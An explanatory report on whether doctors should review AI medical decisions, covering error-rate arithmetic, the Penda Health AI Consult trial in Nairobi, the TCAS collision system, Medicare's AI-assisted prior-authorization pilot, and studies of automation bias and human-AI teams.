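The third premise is that a doctor's review can add more errors than it removes. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel explains this with an AI system that is right 99.9% of the time. Such a system makes one mistake in 1,000 cases. If the reviewing doctor always catches that mistake but also wrongly changes 1% of the correct answers, she removes one error and adds about ten.

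The result depends heavily on how accurate the system is. At 80%, MAI-DxO's score on emergency cases, there are 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A doctor who corrects half of them and spoils 1% of the right answers removes 100 errors and adds eight. In general, review helps if

*c × e > f × (1 − e)*

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct answers that she spoils. At 80% accuracy, *c* has to be more than four times *f*. At 99.9%, it has to be more than 999 times *f*, which hardly any reviewer could manage.

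This assumes that all errors are equally serious. A doctor who adds ten harmless errors and prevents one death has still done some good. A doctor who is worse than the AI overall does not always make the results worse, because she may still be able to tell which of its answers to leave alone.

Doctors may not improve an AI's decisions by checking each one. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate, appeared in about three-quarters of studies on the subject and was strongest among experts. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, adding a human to an AI that was better than the human lowered performance on average.

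### The chess comparison

Medical Economics uses chess as an example of where this might lead. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Medical Economics, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers.

But these dates also count against the third premise. People remained useful as partners to computers for years after they could no longer beat them alone. If medicine follows the same course, AI could still benefit from doctors' help long after it becomes better than them. The studies of AMIE, o3 and MAI-DxO show only that AI can beat doctors who work without it, not that doctors' help has stopped being useful or soon will.

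Testing whether a human partner still helped was also much easier in chess than it is in medicine. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and every game has an undisputed result, so programmers could find out by playing thousands of games. Doctors work with missing information, may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and have to consider what the patient wants.

KevinMD's *The parallel evolution of computer chess and AI in health care* (2025) makes the same comparison but reaches a different conclusion. It predicts that patients will accept medical AI, as passengers have accepted driverless taxis, but argues that physicians should remain the final arbiters and sign off on treatment.

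### Exceptions and interests

The *JAMA* paper does not predict that AI will take over all of medicine. Current robots cannot perform surgery, deliver babies or do colonoscopies alone, and many cognitive tasks are part of such procedures. The paper also makes an exception for radiology, on the view that people and AI work best together there because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Its argument therefore does not yet apply to the radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a head scan.

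They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and models often fail when they have to exchange information with a real user. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim "unproven" for this reason. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics, but he blames the shortage on rules for approval, liability and payment that assume a doctor is in charge. The associations can cite the same shortage as a reason to keep those rules.

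Two of the four authors could profit if they are right. Vinod Khosla invested early in OpenAI and also has money in Curai Health, an online primary care company that his son Neal runs. Neal Khosla has said its mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. The two men did not run the main studies, although Google and Microsoft tested their own products. Vinod Khosla discloses in *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* that doctors supervise the AI assistants at his son's start-up, so he also has money in the arrangement he expects AI to overtake.

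### Better processes, same outcomes

Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor, doubts that doing these tasks better means giving better care. Hospitals have long measured quality by structures, such as staff and equipment; processes, such as ordering the right test; and outcomes, meaning what happens to patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he explains that decades of work on improving hospitals have shown that better processes often leave outcomes unchanged. He mentions a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

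His objection is stronger against some of these studies than others. AMIE was rated on how well it conducted an interview, which is purely a process. A correct diagnosis is closer to an outcome, but it helps only if a treatment exists and the patient takes it. The insulin trial came closest to measuring an outcome because it measured blood sugar, but eight weeks was too short to show whether patients avoided the complications of diabetes.

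Ranji wants comparisons in ordinary care that measure patients' health, their experience, safety and unintended harm. A convincing trial would randomly assign similar patients to AI alone, a doctor alone or a doctor using AI, and follow them long enough to count missed illnesses, hospital admissions and deaths. If patients did at least as well with AI alone, that result would answer most of his objection. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess have announced a study of MAI-DxO with real patients. How well it answers Ranji will depend on whether it measures their health or only the accuracy of their diagnoses.

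A physician's approval of each case is also a process, so the doctors' associations that want to require it should have to show that it improves outcomes too.

### Oversight before and after the decision

Under the *JAMA* proposal, people would still supervise AI, but the system would make each decision by itself. People would set the rules in advance, test the system before it treats anyone, license it for certain tasks, and audit its results afterwards. They might also remain on call, as they do for Waymo's cars.

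Testing would have to be much more extensive than it is now. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes fewer than one error in 1,000 cases, testers would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake. In its main test, MAI-DxO failed about one in six of 304 cases. Emanuel's example of a harmful reviewer assumes a nearly perfect system, although a system does not need to be nearly perfect to be better than a doctor. Regulators would also have to decide whether a new version of a model needs a new test.

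Audits suit this arrangement because they can find repeated faults, but auditors have to learn how each case turned out. A patient with a wrong diagnosis may go to another clinic or get better anyway, and the people who run the system then never learn of the error. Emanuel says no one knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients. Without better follow-up, no one would know how often AI does either, and a regulator could not tell which was safer.

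Some doctors would also have to stay in practice. Emanuel points out that a power cut or cyberattack could shut the computers down, and hospitals would then need people who can treat patients without them.

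## The case for AI supervising humans

People tire, lose concentration and forget rules they know well, especially when they are busy. Software can check every case throughout a night shift for a few cents each. If it only gives warnings, the clinician still makes the decision and can use what they know about the patient. Similarly, Ford uses cameras to check assembly work, and some cars sound an alarm when drivers take their eyes off the road.

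This argument works with a less capable AI than Emanuel's requires. The AI doesn't have to be better than the person it checks, as long as it makes different mistakes. If a doctor misses 5% of cases and an AI checker catches half of those misses, together they miss 2.5%, even if the checker would do worse than the doctor on its own. This only helps if the doctor acts on the warnings and the false alarms don't do more harm than the correct warnings prevent.

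### Warning, veto and command

An AI supervisor can warn a person that something may be wrong, veto an action by blocking it, or go further and command the person to take a particular action.

Suppose software detects that a patient is allergic to a drug the doctor has just prescribed. It could show a warning, stop the pharmacy from releasing the drug, or require the doctor to prescribe a particular substitute. A false warning takes a few seconds to read, although a doctor who sees too many will stop reading them. A false veto leaves a patient without a drug she needs, so a veto is reasonable only where stopping is fairly safe. A command requires the most from the software, which must identify the right action as well as detect a wrong one.

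Good results from a warning system therefore don't justify giving the same system a veto. In a trial of warnings, people ignore some of the bad ones, which improves the results. They can't do that with a veto or a command. But warnings don't help people who ignore them, which was common in Kenya.

### A second reader in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients without a doctor present, provide most of the care. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, told the American radio network NPR, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She had taken a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold when a yellow box on her screen prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred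 him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect that she said she would have missed "on any other day".

The box came from AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Penda's first version worked only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

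The design of the check affected whether officers heeded it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red alerts over missing details in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but there were too many for a busy clinic, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

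### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the tool. It reports the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites against judging AI by process alone. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 of them in the main analysis.

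The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which group the patient's officer was in telephoned each patient on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

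Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). However, the trial did not show that patients benefited, because the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

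The AI group did have better records. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher in the AI group for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Officers' prescribing changed less. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics, wrong malaria prescriptions, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

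The trial was too small to detect the likely effect. Its designers planned for a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, a lot to expect from advice that officers could ignore. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. His co-author Alastair Denniston also points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses treated in primary care get better by themselves, so a better decision often changes little.

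### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Officers without AI did slightly better in the raw figures, but officers with AI did better after adjustment. The paper does not explain the reversal, but its table of patients suggests a reason. Randomly assigning the 103 officers left the clinics unevenly divided between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the comparison group's. For the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%.

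An uneven split like this can reverse a result. Suppose the tool cuts the treatment failure rate from 1% to 0.8% at one clinic, and from 4% to 3.2% at a second clinic whose patients are sicker. If the AI group has 500 patients at each clinic, it has 20 failures. If the comparison group has 800 patients at the first clinic and 200 at the second, it has 16 failures. The AI group has more failures even though the tool cut the failure rate by a fifth at both clinics.

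The adjusted analysis avoids this by allowing each clinic and each officer a different underlying failure rate, so one busy officer with many failures cannot dominate the result. The estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the clinics may differ more than the estimates suggest. The adjusted figure is the better guide to what the tool did, though it is still compatible with no effect. The "23% decrease" in news coverage refers to the adjusted odds of treatment failure, not the number of patients whose treatment failed.

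### What officers did with the red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly so, about 92% in total. It rated 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases.

The panel then judged whether each officer had been right to follow the advice or to depart from it. Only one reading of the counts in the paper's flow diagram fits its totals:

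| What the officer did | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified decisions, officers did not follow the advice in full, and in the other 15 they accepted bad advice. The panel thought officers were right in only 13% of the cases where they departed from an alert.

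Had Penda required officers to obey every red alert, it would have reversed 701 unjustified departures and 104 justified ones, a ratio of nearly seven to one. That seems to favor making red alerts binding, but the count treats a missing line of follow-up advice and a dangerous drug as equal. It also includes only alerts that appeared, so it doesn't show how many errors the tool missed. The 42 poor alerts would also have become orders. If a third of Penda's roughly 1,000 daily visits set off a red alert, officers would receive about 14 unsafe or inappropriate orders a day.

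The panel may also judge officers too harshly. Six physicians reading a record have more time than an officer seeing five patients an hour, and they don't see whether the patient can pay for a test or has already left. In the earlier Penda study, some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even an excellent alert came too late.

### The earlier study, with coaching

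Korom and colleagues had studied the same tool from January to April 2025, in 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians rated 5,666 of these visits from the notes, without knowing who had used the tool. In the main period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

These numbers look better than the trial's because they measure something else. Both studies found better decisions, but neither showed that patients recovered more often. In the earlier study, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said on a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that chance could explain. Most patients did not answer the call.

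Readers also have reason to trust the error figures less than the trial. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits and supplied several of its authors. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than they would have by chance. Raters who work from notes may also give an officer better ratings for writing more down.

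The study's findings on whether officers heeded the alerts are more useful. In the first month, officers who saw red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not show, with both groups at roughly 35% to 40% of visits. The tool had little clear effect on diagnosis or treatment that month. Penda then appointed champions at each clinic, coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The later trial added no incentives of this kind, which may partly explain why officers fully followed so little of the advice.

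Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and barely changed without it. But the officers who ignored the most alerts got worse towards the end. The best practical argument for something stronger than a warning is that warnings do the least for the people who need supervision most.

### When pilots must obey the machine

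In aviation, a machine can give pilots orders. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates how soon they will pass. It first warns the pilots that another aircraft is close. If the danger grows, it orders them to climb or descend, usually within half a minute or so of the closest approach. The two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

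On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller on duty in Zurich, working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, noticed the conflict late. Maintenance had taken his main telephone line out of service and weakened his collision alarm. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the crash. About seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's followed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he couldn't see the TCAS commands. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

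German accident investigators blamed the late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS order. They also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss air traffic company had tolerated thin staffing at night. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, then made it explicit that a pilot must follow a TCAS order even when a controller contradicts it, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not interfere until the encounter is over.

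TCAS therefore overrides the controller's instruction and commands the pilot, who still moves the controls. This is acceptable for several reasons. The first is that the task is narrow, since the system only has to keep two aircraft apart vertically, and instruments can measure the height and distance it needs. It also has fresher information than the controller, whose radar picture updates every few seconds, and there is no time for discussion.

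Coordination matters even more. The aircraft separate if both crews follow TCAS or both follow a competent controller, but they are in danger if one crew follows each, as happened at Überlingen. Leaving the choice to the pilot's judgement would therefore be worse than a rule to always follow TCAS or a rule to always follow the controller. Medicine rarely has this problem, because a clinical officer who rejects an alert doesn't turn another officer's correct decision into a fatal one.

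An unnecessary order also usually does little harm. The aircraft climbs or descends a few hundred feet, and the controller is back in charge within a minute or so. TCAS also follows fixed, published rules that engineers can test on millions of simulated encounters. It does not learn, and is closer to a safety controller than to a language model. AI Consult has almost none of these features. It answers open questions from incomplete notes, its mistakes are hard to predict, and an officer usually has a few minutes to think. The success of TCAS is therefore little reason to let AI Consult give orders.

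### Medicare's check on doctors' orders

Since January 2026, an AI-assisted check has had power over American doctors. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has traditionally let doctors perform most procedures without asking first. In a pilot called WISeR, private companies use AI to help review requests for 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections in the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

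Software can help approve a request, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, wants automatic approvals wherever possible. But CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a reviewer. If she chooses not to make a request at all, the company reviews her claim before Medicare pays it. If she treats the patient after a refusal, she must first warn him that Medicare may not pay. Either of them can appeal a denied claim.

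So a clinician who reviews for the contractor makes the final decision to deny payment. This doesn't forbid the treatment, but for a patient who can't afford the procedure, the effect is much the same. Like other humans in the loop, the clinician may simply accept what the software suggests. Little is known about the contractors' AI systems. The rule guarantees that a human signs off on a denial, but without figures on how often reviewers overturn the software's suggestions, it is unclear whether they judge cases independently.

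### What went wrong

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes widespread delays, denials and reports of harm to patients. CMS was supposed to get decisions within three days, but one request waited 83. A second release, in October, contained letters that CMS had sent to four of the six contractors. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, summarises the complaints:

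| State | Contractor | Problem that CMS raised, February–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denial |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal not working after an extended deadline |

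Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said the faults were technical and had not affected clinical review. Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which meant its AI would not be supervising anyone until then.

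Most of these are failures of administration, and the letters don't show that the software misjudged a patient's needs, though the cause of a delay hardly matters to someone in pain. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Doctors in Ohio wrote that patients had called in tears while waiting. These complaints come from people who dislike the scheme, and Hanson points out that the letters don't show that anyone lost necessary care.

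The payment rules are a more lasting problem. CMS pays contractors a share of the savings from requests that don't lead to a paid claim, whereas the makers of TCAS don't earn more each time it overrules a controller. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. High refusal rates could mean that doctors requested poor care or that contractors refused good care. According to EFF, a low quality score cuts a contractor's pay by only 5% to 10%. A contractor that raised its savings by more than about 11% through extra refusals would earn more even after the largest cut, unless patients appealed successfully or CMS removed the contractor.

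### The programme's defence

CMS replies that some doctors bill Medicare for expensive procedures that don't help and can cause pain, bleeding or infection. The pilot enforces existing coverage rules and excludes emergencies and services that would be dangerous to delay. CMS also says the payment rules discourage wrongful refusals. A contractor bears the cost of every resubmission, gets paid only once per patient and loses its payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS audits decisions and can expel a contractor that is often wrong. It also plans to exempt doctors whose requests nearly always meet the rules.

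Appeals are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because the contractor keeps its share whenever a patient gives up after a refusal. CMS could also relax the limit to non-urgent care. Its planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among the services it might add in later years. Delaying those services for a check is much less safe than delaying a knee operation.

The pilot appears to change what doctors do. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett of the pilot's first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the six states but rose by 14% elsewhere. Other targeted services fell by 22% in those states and by 4% elsewhere. Services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, so the review itself probably caused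 the drop.

The effect faded in the second quarter, and the study cannot separate what the AI contributed from the effect of making doctors ask permission and wait. As the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges, the study also cannot show whether patients needed the care they went without. The number of procedures would fall whether the refusals were right, the refusals were wrong, or doctors stopped asking. To distinguish these explanations, CMS would need doctors with no share in the savings to review a random sample of refused requests. It would also need to find out what happened to patients whose doctors never applied.

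## Whether a human reviewer makes AI decisions better or worse

Emanuel's argument that doctors could make a good AI worse depends on whether they spoil more right answers than they correct errors. With *e* again as the AI's error rate, *c* as the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* as the share of its right answers that she spoils, review changes accuracy by

*e × c − (1 − e) × f*

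Suppose a doctor corrects half of the errors and spoils 5% of the right answers. This is what she does to 1,000 decisions by each of four AI systems:

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 25 | 47.5 | 92.75% |
| 99% | 5 | 49.5 | 94.55% |

The break-even error rate is *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*), or about 9% for this doctor. If the AI errs less often than that, her review lowers accuracy, even though her skill has not changed.

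In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers used an AI to check electronic products for missing, wrong and faulty components, a task modelled on real inspections at Siemens. They overruled 86.4% of the AI's wrong decisions and followed 93.5% of its right ones. At those rates, their review would improve any system that errs more than 7% of the time. Other workers, who also saw a heatmap explaining the AI's decisions, overruled 96.9% of the wrong ones and followed 98.6% of the right ones, which lowers the threshold to 1.4%.

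Human review suits inspection because an item either passes or fails, so a worker who overrules a wrong decision has corrected it. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one, and *c* includes only the cases where she finds it.

### Weighing errors by harm

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose that with the 95% accurate AI, the 25 errors the doctor corrects are missed cancers and the 47.5 she adds are unnecessary follow-up scans. Her review lowers accuracy, but it reduces total harm if a missed cancer is more than 1.9 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. With the 80% accurate AI, she corrects 100 errors and adds 40, so her review increases total harm if the added errors are more than 2.5 times as harmful as the corrected ones.

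*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) graded medical advice from AI systems on 100 cases adapted from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. It counted a moderate error as 8 mild ones and a severe error as 24. On this scale, a reviewer who prevents one severe error could add 23 mild ones and still reduce harm. But the researchers chose these weights because they gave a stable ranking of the AI systems, which doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad for a patient as a mild one.

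They also found that more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. A reviewer can see a wrong drug in a treatment plan, but has to think of a missing test herself. Her *c* may therefore be lowest for some of the most harmful errors.

### Results from 106 experiments

According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in a BMJ journal, the "fundamental theorem" of informatics holds that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this idea in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's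 output and made the final decision, much like a human in the loop.

The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, so that different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

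One team in the collection used the same set-up for several tasks. On bird photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people only 55% and the two together 69%. The formula implies that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the bird photographs. On the hotel reviews, they changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

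The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing, although chance could explain that gain. Reviewing text may be easier because the reviewer can keep the good parts and rewrite the rest. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were high for AI drafts revised by a physician, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for those by AI alone.

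Most of these 106 experiments used older AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents find and read the studies, and the October run covered 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. This shortfall looks larger than the one found in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Fewer than a tenth of the results included how AI performed alone, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step.

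Health care follows a similar pattern. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. AI generally helped the clinicians, but clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

Doctors with an AI system perform better on average than doctors without one, and this is the comparison a hospital should use when deciding whether to give its doctors the system. To decide whether a doctor must approve the AI's decisions, the hospital should compare the doctor and AI together with the AI alone. When the AI is better than the doctor, the AI alone performs better on average.

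### Why a better AI is harder to review

Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, an AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree 230 times on average, with the doctor right in 40 of those cases and the AI right in 190. If the doctor overrides the AI whenever they disagree, accuracy falls to 80%. If she always accepts the AI's answer, accuracy stays at 95% and her review adds nothing. She improves on the AI's accuracy only if, when they disagree, she is more than 4.75 times as likely to override it when she is right as when she is wrong.

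*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out the general conditions under which a human-AI team outperforms both its members. The result depends on how well each member can identify and correct the other's errors. Accuracy alone doesn't determine this, because two equally accurate partners may make the same mistakes or different ones.

In seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI can make people correct it less. If that is common, *c* depends on the AI as well as the reviewer. A doctor who corrects half the errors of an 80% accurate system may correct far fewer when the system is 99% accurate, because she has little reason to expect an error in any given case. The last row of the table above would then overstate her performance.

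### Doctors with chatbots

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

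*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) later tested a more structured system with 70 doctors, using the same cases and scoring method. A customised GPT-4 gave its own analysis, then listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before forming their own opinion, and others afterwards.

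A third comparison, in *RareLens* (2026), covered rare diseases and counted only cases in which every step of care was successful.

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (mean score) | 75% | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second | 87% |
| *RareLens* (full success) | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

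The 2024 trial did not really test human review, although it seems to show doctors wasting most of what GPT-4 could offer. The doctors asked GPT-4 questions in their own way, while the 92% came from a prompt that the researchers had refined, so the doctors never saw that answer to approve or change it. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the trial did not test any explanation for the gap, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing correct suggestions.

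In the second trial, doctors with AI did nearly as well as the AI alone, and the difference could be due to chance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial about treatment and other patient-care decisions, doctors with GPT-4 also scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 doctors worked on five cases each, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

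These two results weaken the claim that doctors always lower the accuracy of an AI that outperforms them. They aren't a good argument for compulsory review either, because a doctor who only matches the AI adds time without improving accuracy.

Wu and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-5.4, in a trial they added to a later version of their study. In April 2026, 101 American doctors each wrote plans for six cases. Doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but still worse than leading models alone. Those using GPT-5.4 exchanged only 1.8 messages with it per case on average, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans.

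The trial also gives the best evidence that doctors know useful things that are missing from the AI's replies. If the doctors had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or the AI's replies to them. The doctors lost points mainly by leaving out the AI's advice, which a better way of combining the two could prevent.

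### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias lowers *c*, because a reviewer who trusts the AI too much lets its errors through. Qazi and colleagues measured this effect in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors in the study had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which should have made them unusually wary. According to NEJM Clinician, each doctor received six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. Those who had the faulty version scored 14 percentage points lower.

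So neither training nor free choice was enough to protect the doctors. The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points may combine harm from bad advice with help that the other group got from good advice. The researchers also planted the errors, so the result does not show how often doctors would meet such errors at work.

The trial is sometimes relevant to a different question from whether to leave doctors out. A reviewer who accepts everything has a *c* and an *f* of zero, so she doesn't change the AI's accuracy. Automation bias therefore makes her review useless, but not harmful, compared with using AI alone. It is harmful compared with a doctor working alone, who might have got the case right without seeing the AI's wrong answer. Knowable Magazine reports such an effect in breast imaging, where even experienced radiologists became much less accurate when they saw incorrect AI predictions.

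### Rejecting right advice

Algorithm aversion raises *f*, because a reviewer who trusts the AI too little replaces its right answers with her own wrong ones. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School gave an example in a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. His team had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy. They gave its output too little weight, which his team calls "automation neglect".

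*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect a tumour because of the same shadow, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than a second sign of disease would be.

Clinicians also reject good advice when they treat real patients, as Penda's clinical officers did when they departed from sound red alerts.

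Telling reviewers to be more careful does not solve both problems, because a doctor who becomes more sceptical of everything the AI suggests will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its right answers. If the AI is 95% accurate, a one-point rise in the share of right answers rejected (*f*) loses as much accuracy as a 19-point rise in the share of errors caught (*c*) gains. A general change in trust moves both rates in the same direction, so reviewers need help telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

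### Who should judge first

Having doctors write down their opinion before they see the AI's may limit automation bias. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation first.

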